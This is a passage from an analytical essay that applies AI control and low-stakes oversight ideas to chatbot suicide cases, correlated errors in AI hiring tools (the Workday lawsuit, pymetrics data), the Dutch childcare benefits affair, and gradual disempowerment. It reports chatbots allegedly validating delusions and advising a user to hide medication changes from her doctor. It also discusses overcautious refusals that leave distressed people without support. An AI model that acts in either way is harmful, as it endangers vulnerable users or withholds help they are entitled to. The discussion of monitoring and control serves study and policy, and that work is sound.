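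A developer can correct a model without proof that it caused harm, as long as the developer recognises that an answer was worse than a well-behaved system would have given. If ChatGPT did advise Wan to conceal a change in medication from her doctor, that was a bad answer even if she would have died anyway. Courts have good reason to require proof of causation, since they are deciding who is liable for a particular death.

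### Possible benefits

Chatbots may also help people in distress. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can support people and guide them towards friends, family or professionals. Its October post doesn't measure this benefit, but the idea is plausible. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of conversations where users relied heavily on Claude, the users' other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. A chatbot that refused to talk about suicide might leave some of these people with nobody to talk to.

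If chatbots do save lives, they could prevent more deaths than they contribute to, even if some of the allegations in the lawsuits are true. This would be a good reason not to ban them, but it would not excuse the bad answers, because a well-behaved chatbot could provide the same support without validating a delusion or encouraging someone to die. As with flattery, the right comparison is with the best answer developers could realistically achieve.

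An unnecessary refusal can also lead to a death that a kind answer would have prevented. People harmed by excessive caution are harder to identify and very unlikely to sue, so developers who respond only to lawsuits could make their chatbots too cautious with people who have nowhere else to go.

### Acting during the conversation

Retraining comes too late for the person in crisis, so some protection has to work during the conversation. OpenAI now routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and has expanded access to crisis hotlines. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Control researchers recommend a similar approach to concentrated failures, in which suspicious actions are checked before they take effect.

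Having people check every case would be expensive. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, the work would take 300,000 hours, or about 7,500 full-time reviewers. Strangers would also be reading some of people's most private conversations, many of them flagged by mistake, and a review the next day could still come too late. So most of the protection has to be automatic, and developers have to test it before release on deliberately difficult conversations, especially long ones, where severe distortion tends to build up. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI describes this as a large improvement, but it still allows for a failure rate of up to one in twenty on such conversations.

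## One hiring system used by many employers

A wrongly rejected job application rarely puts anyone in danger, and an employer can study thousands of rejections before changing its software. Hiring software therefore seems to fit the low-stakes category much better than a chatbot that talks to people in crisis. But when many employers use the same software, its mistakes may fall on the same people wherever they apply, and an employer that audits only its own decisions would not notice this pattern.

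### The lawsuit against Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in a California federal court in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. Some did so within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

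The dispute now concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new vacancy.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which is when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether intentionally or not, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. She reasoned that they share the central question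 of whether Workday's AI disadvantages people over 40, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. Workday had objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed about the case. At this stage she had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible, and she did not rule on whether they were true.

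Several rulings in 2026 also went mostly against Workday. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June, she let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities or illnesses through indirect signs such as gaps in employment (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

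Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings and gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three tools, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence the tools ever scored most of the 15,000.

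### What remains unproven

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, or that it caused anyone's rejection. Mobley's own record is not enough to decide either question. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to a job, about 13% of people who applied for a hundred jobs would get none by chance alone (0.98^100).

According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by a law firm that advises employers, the plaintiffs' experts found disparities in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't show how large the disparities are. If employers rejected about 80% of applicants, a gap of 18 standard deviations would mean a difference in rejection rates of about ten percentage points between two groups of 10,000 people, but only about one point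 between two groups of a million.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. It also says the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection through Workday's website is weak evidence that AI was responsible. But this doesn't show that the tools had no effect, since most applications fail at any employer. To find out, someone would have to compare the rejection rates of similar applicants with and without the tools.

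The lawsuit is about protected groups. A shared system could also exclude people who have nothing in common except that the system underrates them, and discrimination law gives most of them no remedy.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and every applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same system, one that wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 20%.

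Each employer's audit would show an error rate of 20% in both cases. The average number of wrong rejections is also the same, at two per applicant. With independent errors, about three-quarters of applicants get one, two or three wrong rejections, and nearly everyone still has several employers to choose from. With the shared system, four-fifths of applicants get no wrong rejections and one-fifth are wrongly rejected by all ten employers.

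Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose one applicant in ten has an unusual background, and each employer has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting such a person. If the chance is about 13% for everyone else, the overall error rate is still 20%.

| How the errors fall | Error rate in each employer's audit | Rejected by all ten, per million suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 0.1 |
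| 80% risk for one applicant in ten, 13% for the rest | 20% | about 10,700 |
| On the same people every time | 20% | 200,000 |

In the middle row, the ten employers decide separately but tend to underrate the same minority. This shared tendency makes rejection by all ten about 100,000 times as common as it would be if their errors were independent. An employer couldn't discover this by auditing more of its own decisions, because it would also need to know what the other nine decided.

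### Shared errors in language models

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result: a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation, which *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines as people getting a negative outcome from every model they encounter. Bommasani and colleagues hypothesised that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, would tend to fail the same people. Toups and colleagues studied this hypothesis further in 2023.

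Employers who screen applicants with language models may not avoid the problem by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On a second set of 14,042 questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so using better models may not add variety.

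Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). If all had used one model that always gave the same ranking, it would have been 75%. Using different models therefore excludes far fewer applicants than using a single model, but far more than independent decisions would.

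The 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job. Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings, and the models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of that agreement. If a person rates a résumé too low, every reasonably accurate model will appear to rate it too high.

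The errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion in simulated hiring decisions. It also notes that earlier studies disagreed on whether such models favour men or women, so an employer can't safely assume it knows which sex a model favours.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like the client's current employees. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Mobley's complaint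 alleges that Workday's tools gave employers access to pymetrics, but pymetrics is not one of the three tools now in dispute, and the study does not test Workday's own software.

The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were then unlikely to look at those applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applications, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rate, and complete rejection was more common than that baseline for every number of applications.

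One cause is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results. Someone who played badly because they were ill would have had those results used in every application for most of a year. Another cause is that different employers sometimes used the same model. There were 42 such models, and an applicant rejected by one would get the same result at any other employer that used it.

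For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of complete rejection was about what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who never used the same software would tend to reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and acknowledge that this limits their finding. They showed that rejections were correlated, but not how many of them were mistakes.

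The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, but many of these would have been for jobs in the wrong city or occupation. When the simulation limited people to jobs similar to ones they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

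### Doubts about the harm

Raghavan, who helped to formalise the worry about monoculture, has since partially defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and conclude that the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive against monoculture in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much total welfare can fall in a mathematical model of hiring, and finds no grave risk.

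Total welfare might hardly change, because employers still have the same number of jobs to fill. If they all overlook one person, they will hire somebody else. Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose the job they like best.

These arguments are good evidence against the idea that a shared system must damage the economy as a whole. They are less reassuring about the people it excludes, because a measure of total welfare offsets a rejected applicant's loss with someone else's gain. That is harder to accept when the losses keep falling on the same people. One long search for work is probably much more harmful than ten short ones, since long unemployment uses up savings and may damage health.

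### The framing trap

In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the framing trap, which is defining a system too narrowly to include the people and institutions that produce the harm. An employer falls into this trap if it checks only its own hiring software and concludes that applicants are safe, when the harm comes from ten employers making the same hiring error.

Control researchers could easily do the same, because they usually study one developer's deployment. For example, Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns how many errors would cause an unacceptable outcome in a single deployment inside an AI company. If ten organisations each produced a sound argument of this kind but their systems shared a blind spot, none of the arguments would cover the combined effect.

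*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that alignment researchers concentrate on technical components, although safety also depends on how people and institutions use a system. Its main evidence is a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of which never define "values". This finding supports the criticism that the research is vague more directly than the criticism that its scope is too narrow.

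Control researchers can reply that a narrow boundary makes claims testable. A developer can count the errors in its own records, retrain the model and check whether errors become rarer. Nobody can do this with the whole labour market, and a claim about society may be too vague for any evidence to refute. A narrow boundary also makes it clear who has to fix a fault inside one company. A boundary around the AI company includes most of what matters in a rogue internal deployment.

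This is a good reason to begin with narrow claims, but broader claims can also be testable. Bommasani and colleagues treated a vendor and all its clients as one system, and they could still state precisely what independent decisions would look like and show that the data didn't match.

But pooling more data can make an audit worse, because a vendor that favoured one group for some jobs and another group for others could look fair on average. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black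 applicants.

### What a wider audit would need

An auditor looking for correlated failure has to keep positions separate while tracking each applicant across employers. The pymetrics data allowed this because every applicant had a single identification number. American employers report the makeup of their workforce to the government, but only as anonymous totals, so an auditor can't use those reports to tell whether the same person was rejected everywhere.

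The auditor would also need to know which rejections were mistakes. Employers seldom find out how someone they turned down would have done in the job. Several employers could interview a small random sample of the applicants whom the software rejected, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. If the interviews were reliable, this would give an estimate of the error rate, and linked records would show whether the errors affected the same people.

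Getting the records may be harder than analysing them. In May 2026, a judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests from the plaintiffs, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

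Bommasani and colleagues had an easier time because pymetrics chose to share its data and gave up any right to veto the results. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to do the same, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### The five conditions applied

The requirement that some output be worse than a well-behaved system's is met if a better system would have recognised the applicant's ability. But if a 20% error rate is the best anyone can currently achieve, no employer's system is worse than it should be, even though a fifth of suitable applicants may be rejected everywhere. The fault appears only at the level of the vendor, which could have supplied its clients with different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about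 individuals. By supplying a mix of these models, a vendor could spread its mistakes over more people without making any employer's choices less accurate. An applicant's result would then depend partly on which model happened to assess them, but rejection by one employer would no longer mean rejection by all of them.

A typical rejection does little damage, but under Christiano's formula a single rejection can count as much more harmful. The formula measures the harm from each decision on the assumption that all later decisions go well. On that assumption, the first nine wrong rejections do an applicant little harm, because the tenth employer would still give them a fair hearing. The tenth wrong rejection then accounts for all the harm of being shut out. The cap on the harm from one decision, ρ, therefore has to be large enough to cover that last rejection, which looks exactly like the others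 in an employer's records. If all ten employers use one model and one stored set of results, it is arguably more accurate to count a single decision with ten consequences.

Reviewers at a single employer can't tell the two worlds in the arithmetic apart, however skilled they are. They could if the records were linked, so this condition fails because of how organisations divide up the data, not because the judgement is too difficult.

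There is usually time to correct the problem. Unemployment does its worst damage over months, and an employer can invite someone to apply again, even if the original job is gone. A vendor that checked for repeated rejections every few weeks could prevent much of the harm. A lawsuit is far too slow. Mobley filed his in 2023, and in late 2026 the court still had not decided whom he could represent.

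The weakest point is that those able to correct the system may not see its effects or act on them. Applicants see only their own rejections, and many don't know that AI was involved. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think this may explain why so few have sued. Each employer sees only its own applicants and may be content with the people it hires. The vendor is best placed to see the whole pattern, but its contracts may restrict what it can look at, and it is paid by employers, who lose little when a good applicant is overlooked everywhere. The harm may therefore continue because nobody sees the whole pattern, whereas in the Dutch childcare benefits affair officials had warnings and failed to act on them.

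## Wrongful fraud findings in Dutch childcare benefits

For about ten years, the Dutch tax service made parents repay whole years of childcare benefits over small errors, and it treated many parents as fraudsters. Some lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, according to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials checked. But the harshest rule was older than the model, and much of the damage came from decisions officials made without it.

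### How small errors became large debts

The Netherlands introduced the childcare allowance in 2005. The tax service's benefits department pays it in advance and checks many claims later. In the early years, this could take as long as five years. The amount depends on income, so the poorest parents generally receive the most and have the most to repay if something is wrong with their claim.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes the department's "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. A family could have to repay the whole year's allowance because of a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution, even though the money had already been spent on childcare. If a parent received €10,000 and paid all but €500 of their own share of the costs, the department would demand the full €10,000. Under a change that tax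 officials proposed in 2014, it would have demanded €500.

Parents who couldn't pay could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their means. The department refused if it thought the debt probably came from malice or gross negligence. The parent in the example would then owe about €417 a month for two years, and the tax service could seize the family's car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people were labelled as malicious or grossly negligent. When the government later checked a random sample, 94% of the labels were unjustified by its current criteria. Some of them were unjustified only because officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so the figure doesn't show that 94% of the parents had done nothing wrong.

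The department also punished parents in groups. In 2013 the tax service set up a team, known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to find childcare agencies and other intermediaries that organised fraud. When it suspected an agency, the department could stop the allowance of every parent who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials discussed this as an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but they had no data to support those figures. In the CAF 11 case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department pursued the parents who used it anyway.

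### The scoring model

The department used its model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019, according to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Every month, the model scored each new or changed application between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for.

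The indicators for childcare included the type of care, the distance between the home and the carer, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the applicant had a partner. They also included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Dutch applicants with a second nationality counted as Dutch. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), documents this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax service said it had used it since 2013. The authority found the practice discriminatory and later fined the tax service €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

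The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so it predicted errors rather than fraud. As it received more correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship, citizenship lost its predictive value, and the department removed it as an indicator. Retraining over five years brought the model closer to the objective its owners had set, roughly as one would expect from Christiano's low-stakes argument. But retraining on that objective could not have shown that a missing signature shouldn't cost a family €10,000.

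Reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for selection. This may have kept them from prejudging applicants, but it also meant they couldn't notice when the reason was bad. They checked the application and asked for documents if something looked wrong. The department could wrongly cut the allowance if the parents didn't send these or if it failed to register them properly. New applicants sometimes waited months for their money.

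### What each cause contributed

The recovery rule explains most of the severity. The department adopted it in 2009, four years before it had the model, and by 2012 parents who used the agency De Appelbloesem were facing large repayment demands. If the department had reclaimed only what parents had underpaid, those selected by the model would usually have faced a delay and a modest bill.

Officials' decisions explain much of the scale. No law required full recovery, group stops or careless findings of malice. The department also had a financial reason to be strict. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on the understanding that it would recoup this amount every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. In the accounts, a wrongful demand that nobody overturned counted the same as a justified one. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024),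 found that such funding arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

The model influenced who got checked. The finance ministry found that single parents, people without Dutch citizenship and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare. This was partly because low earners receive the largest allowances, but the ministry could not rule out bias. Either way, the model directed checks towards people for whom an error was especially expensive.

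The model probably did not select most of the victims. An employee told the data protection authority that staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. If that happened every month, the model sent about 8,000 childcare applications for review while it was in use, whereas the government later recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The comparison is rough because the department also said it reviewed, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8. The 2020 inquiry doesn't settle the question because risk profiles were outside its remit.

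### Fifteen years of warnings

The two inquiries, the data protection authority and the finance ministry's letter leave little doubt that people in charge heard about the problem. Most of what follows comes from the 2020 inquiry.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The Council of State, as legal adviser, recommends a clause for cases of extreme hardship | Cabinet and parliament | Passed the law without one |
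| 2009 | The government's own lawyer says the department can reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it | Benefits department | Chose full recovery and defended it in court |
| 2012 | Officials advise against reclaiming every year's allowance from the De Appelbloesem parents | Frans Weekers, junior finance minister | Preferred a milder approach, but gave way after the Council of State upheld full recovery |
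| 2013–14 | A memo, and then letters from and on behalf of parents, describe the large repayments | Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister | Asked nothing further about the memo and left the policy alone |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, and social affairs officials | Wiebes agreed, the officials did not, and he let it drop |
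| March 2017 | An internal adviser reports errors in CAF 11 and recommends compensation | Benefits management | Declined, and Wiebes never heard of it |
| April 2017 | An informant says the department may be selecting parents by nationality | Data protection authority | Asked the tax service, which wrongly denied it in July and corrected itself in 2019 |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman calls for apologies and compensation in CAF 11 | Wiebes, then his successor, Menno Snel | Snel approved apologies to some parents, told them to claim damages individually and took the case to be isolated |
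| 2018–19 | Journalists and members of parliament press for answers | Snel | Accepted the case for compensation in June 2019, but let forced collection continue in similar cases until parliament insisted in November |
| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons its earlier rulings | Government | Completed a switch to proportionate recovery that it had decided on two weeks before |

The Council of State both advises on legislation and serves as the highest court for such disputes. Its advisers had wanted a hardship exception, but for years its judges upheld full recovery. The department had itself chosen the strict reading of the law, then treated the judges' approval as proof that it had no choice.

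Ministers told the inquiry that they had heard about individual cases but had not grasped the scale. Weekers and Wiebes blamed a "layer of loam" in the tax service that kept information from reaching them. What happened to the 2017 memo supports this explanation, although it is a convenient one for former ministers. Responsibility was also split. The social affairs ministry set the policy and the finance ministry's department collected the money, so each could blame the other.

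### Compensation by 2026

By March 2026, about 69,000 people had applied for compensation. The government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and paid them over €40,000 each on average, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). That comes to at least €1.7 billion. About 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received compensation.

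The number of real victims is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven sources who had been closely involved in assessing claims told NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, at most about 23,000 of the recognised parents were real victims. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

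Payments for further losses are still behind schedule. In September 2026 the foundation that most parents choose for these claims was completing about 300 a month, but it needed to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. The state's liability may also grow, because a Hague court has held it liable for harm to the children of one victim. The ruling was published in November and is the subject of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de*.

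### Oversight without a willing overseer

The recovery rule made a single decision dangerous. In the earlier example, proportionate recovery cuts the damage from one error by 95% without any change to the model. Much of the case otherwise looks low-stakes, because the department made many separate decisions over many years and could easily have reversed a wrongful demand if it had acted within weeks.

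A reviewer could easily have found the fault by checking ten malice labels at random. If 94% of the labels were unjustified, the reviewer would expect to find about nine bad ones. Even if only half had been unjustified, the chance of drawing ten sound ones would have been about 0.1%. In effect, the department had a successful audit in March 2017, when its own adviser identified the errors in CAF 11 and proposed a remedy, but managers read the advice and rejected it.

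AI control research mostly deals with the steps before that point and assumes that overseers who find a fault will want it corrected. That assumption is reasonable for an AI company that would itself suffer from the fault. But the benefits department lost nothing by demanding too much, and its budget gave it a reason to continue.

Those in charge were unwilling in different ways. Weekers and Wiebes both favoured a milder approach but didn't push for it, and Asscher didn't ask how many parents the rule affected. Clear figures might have prompted these ministers to act, but would probably have had less effect on the managers, who had a specific case in front of them.

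The parents had strong reason to want a correction but couldn't force one. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the tax authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions, and parents could get no meaningful information about the model. The authorities handled objections slowly and didn't review them independently enough of the original decision. Parents who went to court often lost. The pressure that finally worked came from journalists, members of parliament and the ombudsman, none of whom answered to the tax authorities.

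Some protections don't depend on persuading anyone. For example, the law could have automatically suspended collection whenever a parent objected. OpenAI adopted a similar default for serious alerts after the Hugging Face attack. Some fraudsters would have used such a rule to delay payment, and the state would have lost money, but that loss is much easier to bear than the loss of a home.

The House of Representatives' second inquiry blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies that carried out the policy and the courts. Better monitoring of the model would not have made the courts fairer to parents, and providing a remedy seems to be the government's job rather than that of an AI safety method. Developers and agencies are still responsible for checking whether a remedy exists, because anyone who calls a system low-stakes is predicting that somebody will correct its errors. A safety case that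 relies on that prediction should show who receives the audit results and who can compel them to act.

Technical design can help a little with this. In 2021 the department piloted a replacement model on 500 rent benefit applications. Reviewers could see why the new model had selected an application, and they passed the reason on to the applicant. With that information, parents would at least have known what to contest.

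### Whether anyone lost control

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider definition, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss. Control also comes in levels and is relative to a person or group, so one party may keep it while another loses it.

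By this definition, the parents lost control of their finances and, in some cases, of where they lived. The officials kept control of the model. They were free to stop using it, and did so in November 2019 because they needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints.

Parliament is harder to classify. It failed badly at its goal of helping parents pay for childcare, but it also wanted a tough line on fraud and largely got one. A legislature that achieves a bad goal hasn't lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, even if it later regrets the result.

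Their definition helps identify what went wrong. They argue that whoever is in control needs accurate information about the world, enough different ways to respond to it, and subordinate bodies whose goals fit the overall goal. The Dutch government fell short on all three. Ministers didn't learn the scale of the problem, the law had no exception for hardship, and a department had to earn back its budget from the people it was meant to support.

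But this diagnosis would hardly change if the department had selected applications by hand. It is therefore reasonable to call the affair a loss of control if one specifies that the parents lost it. Calling it a loss of control over AI stretches the term and misplaces the blame. It would also blur a distinction that control researchers need, between AI that its operators cannot stop and AI that harms people even though its operators can stop it. The officials here could have switched the model off at any time, but their ability to do so did not protect the parents.

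## Gradual loss of human influence without a misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that people could slowly lose most of their influence over the institutions they depend on, as companies, governments and individuals hand more and more of their work to AI systems that do what their users ask. An auditor might find no bad decisions in this process, whereas one could have found thousands in the Dutch benefits affair. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of influence could happen without any sudden takeover and could end as badly as one.

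### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Votes and purchases give people some direct control. People also have influence because companies can't run without workers, and states can't run without taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work, the influence people have from being needed weakens even if no law changes.

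The process could begin in the economy. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper or better, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. As wages shrink, people lose bargaining power at work. They also have less to spend, which gives companies less reason to make what people want.

A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it can instead tax a few highly automated companies and run the country with AI, it loses less by ignoring the public. Rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil, already depend less on their citizens' work.

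In culture, AI systems would produce more of what people read, watch and discuss. In the past, communities whose customs ruined their members' ability to work tended to lose out to others, which limited how harmful customs could become. That limit mostly disappears once the economy no longer needs people's work.

Each change can speed up the others. Owners of automated companies can pay for lobbying and for media that make further automation look natural. A public that sees human decisions as slow and error-prone will object less when the government automates its offices. AI may also give the state more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become global and permanent. They consider human extinction plausible, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that could go to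 other uses.

But the same links could help people. Voters who still have power can tax automated companies, and people who receive that money keep some influence as consumers. So feedback alone doesn't determine whether people lose influence.

### Accumulative and decisive risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

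Her illustration is set in 2040. After years of AI-made disinformation, mass surveillance, insecure household devices and unemployment, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Somebody could object to most of the acts in this story at the time. Police can investigate a cyberattack, and a developer can train its model not to write disinformation. But the combined effect of such acts might escape notice. Gradual disempowerment requires neither these acts nor a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and well off but lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their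 influence.

Christiano's world that deteriorates in "a thousand tiny pieces" lies between these two. It has so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days, but people can't understand the steps, so better oversight would help. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, people could understand and approve of every piece.

### When an audit finds nothing

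Suppose a city's planning department uses AI to sort objections to building projects, then to draft replies, and eventually to recommend decisions. Each step saves money, and the system is accurate and polite. Ten years later, none of the staff can judge an application without it, and councillors approve whatever it recommends. A reviewer who read every output would find nothing to correct. In the audit formula, the chance of recognising a bad action doesn't matter because there are no bad actions.

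The first condition for treating a harm as low-stakes, that some output be worse than a well-behaved system's, therefore fails.

In this example, a really well-behaved system would probably have warned the city that its staff were losing their skills, and developers could train systems to give such warnings. But the warning might change nothing. A system that refused useful work because of its distant effects on society would be making a political decision for its users, who would lose influence that way too.

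Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out another problem with judging a system by its eventual effects. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have counted as aligned, given what anyone knew then. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging by consequences would mean relabelling it as misaligned. Almost any bad outcome could then count as misalignment, which would make claims of misalignment untestable. Großmann wants people to set the standard in advance. The planning system would pass most such standards.

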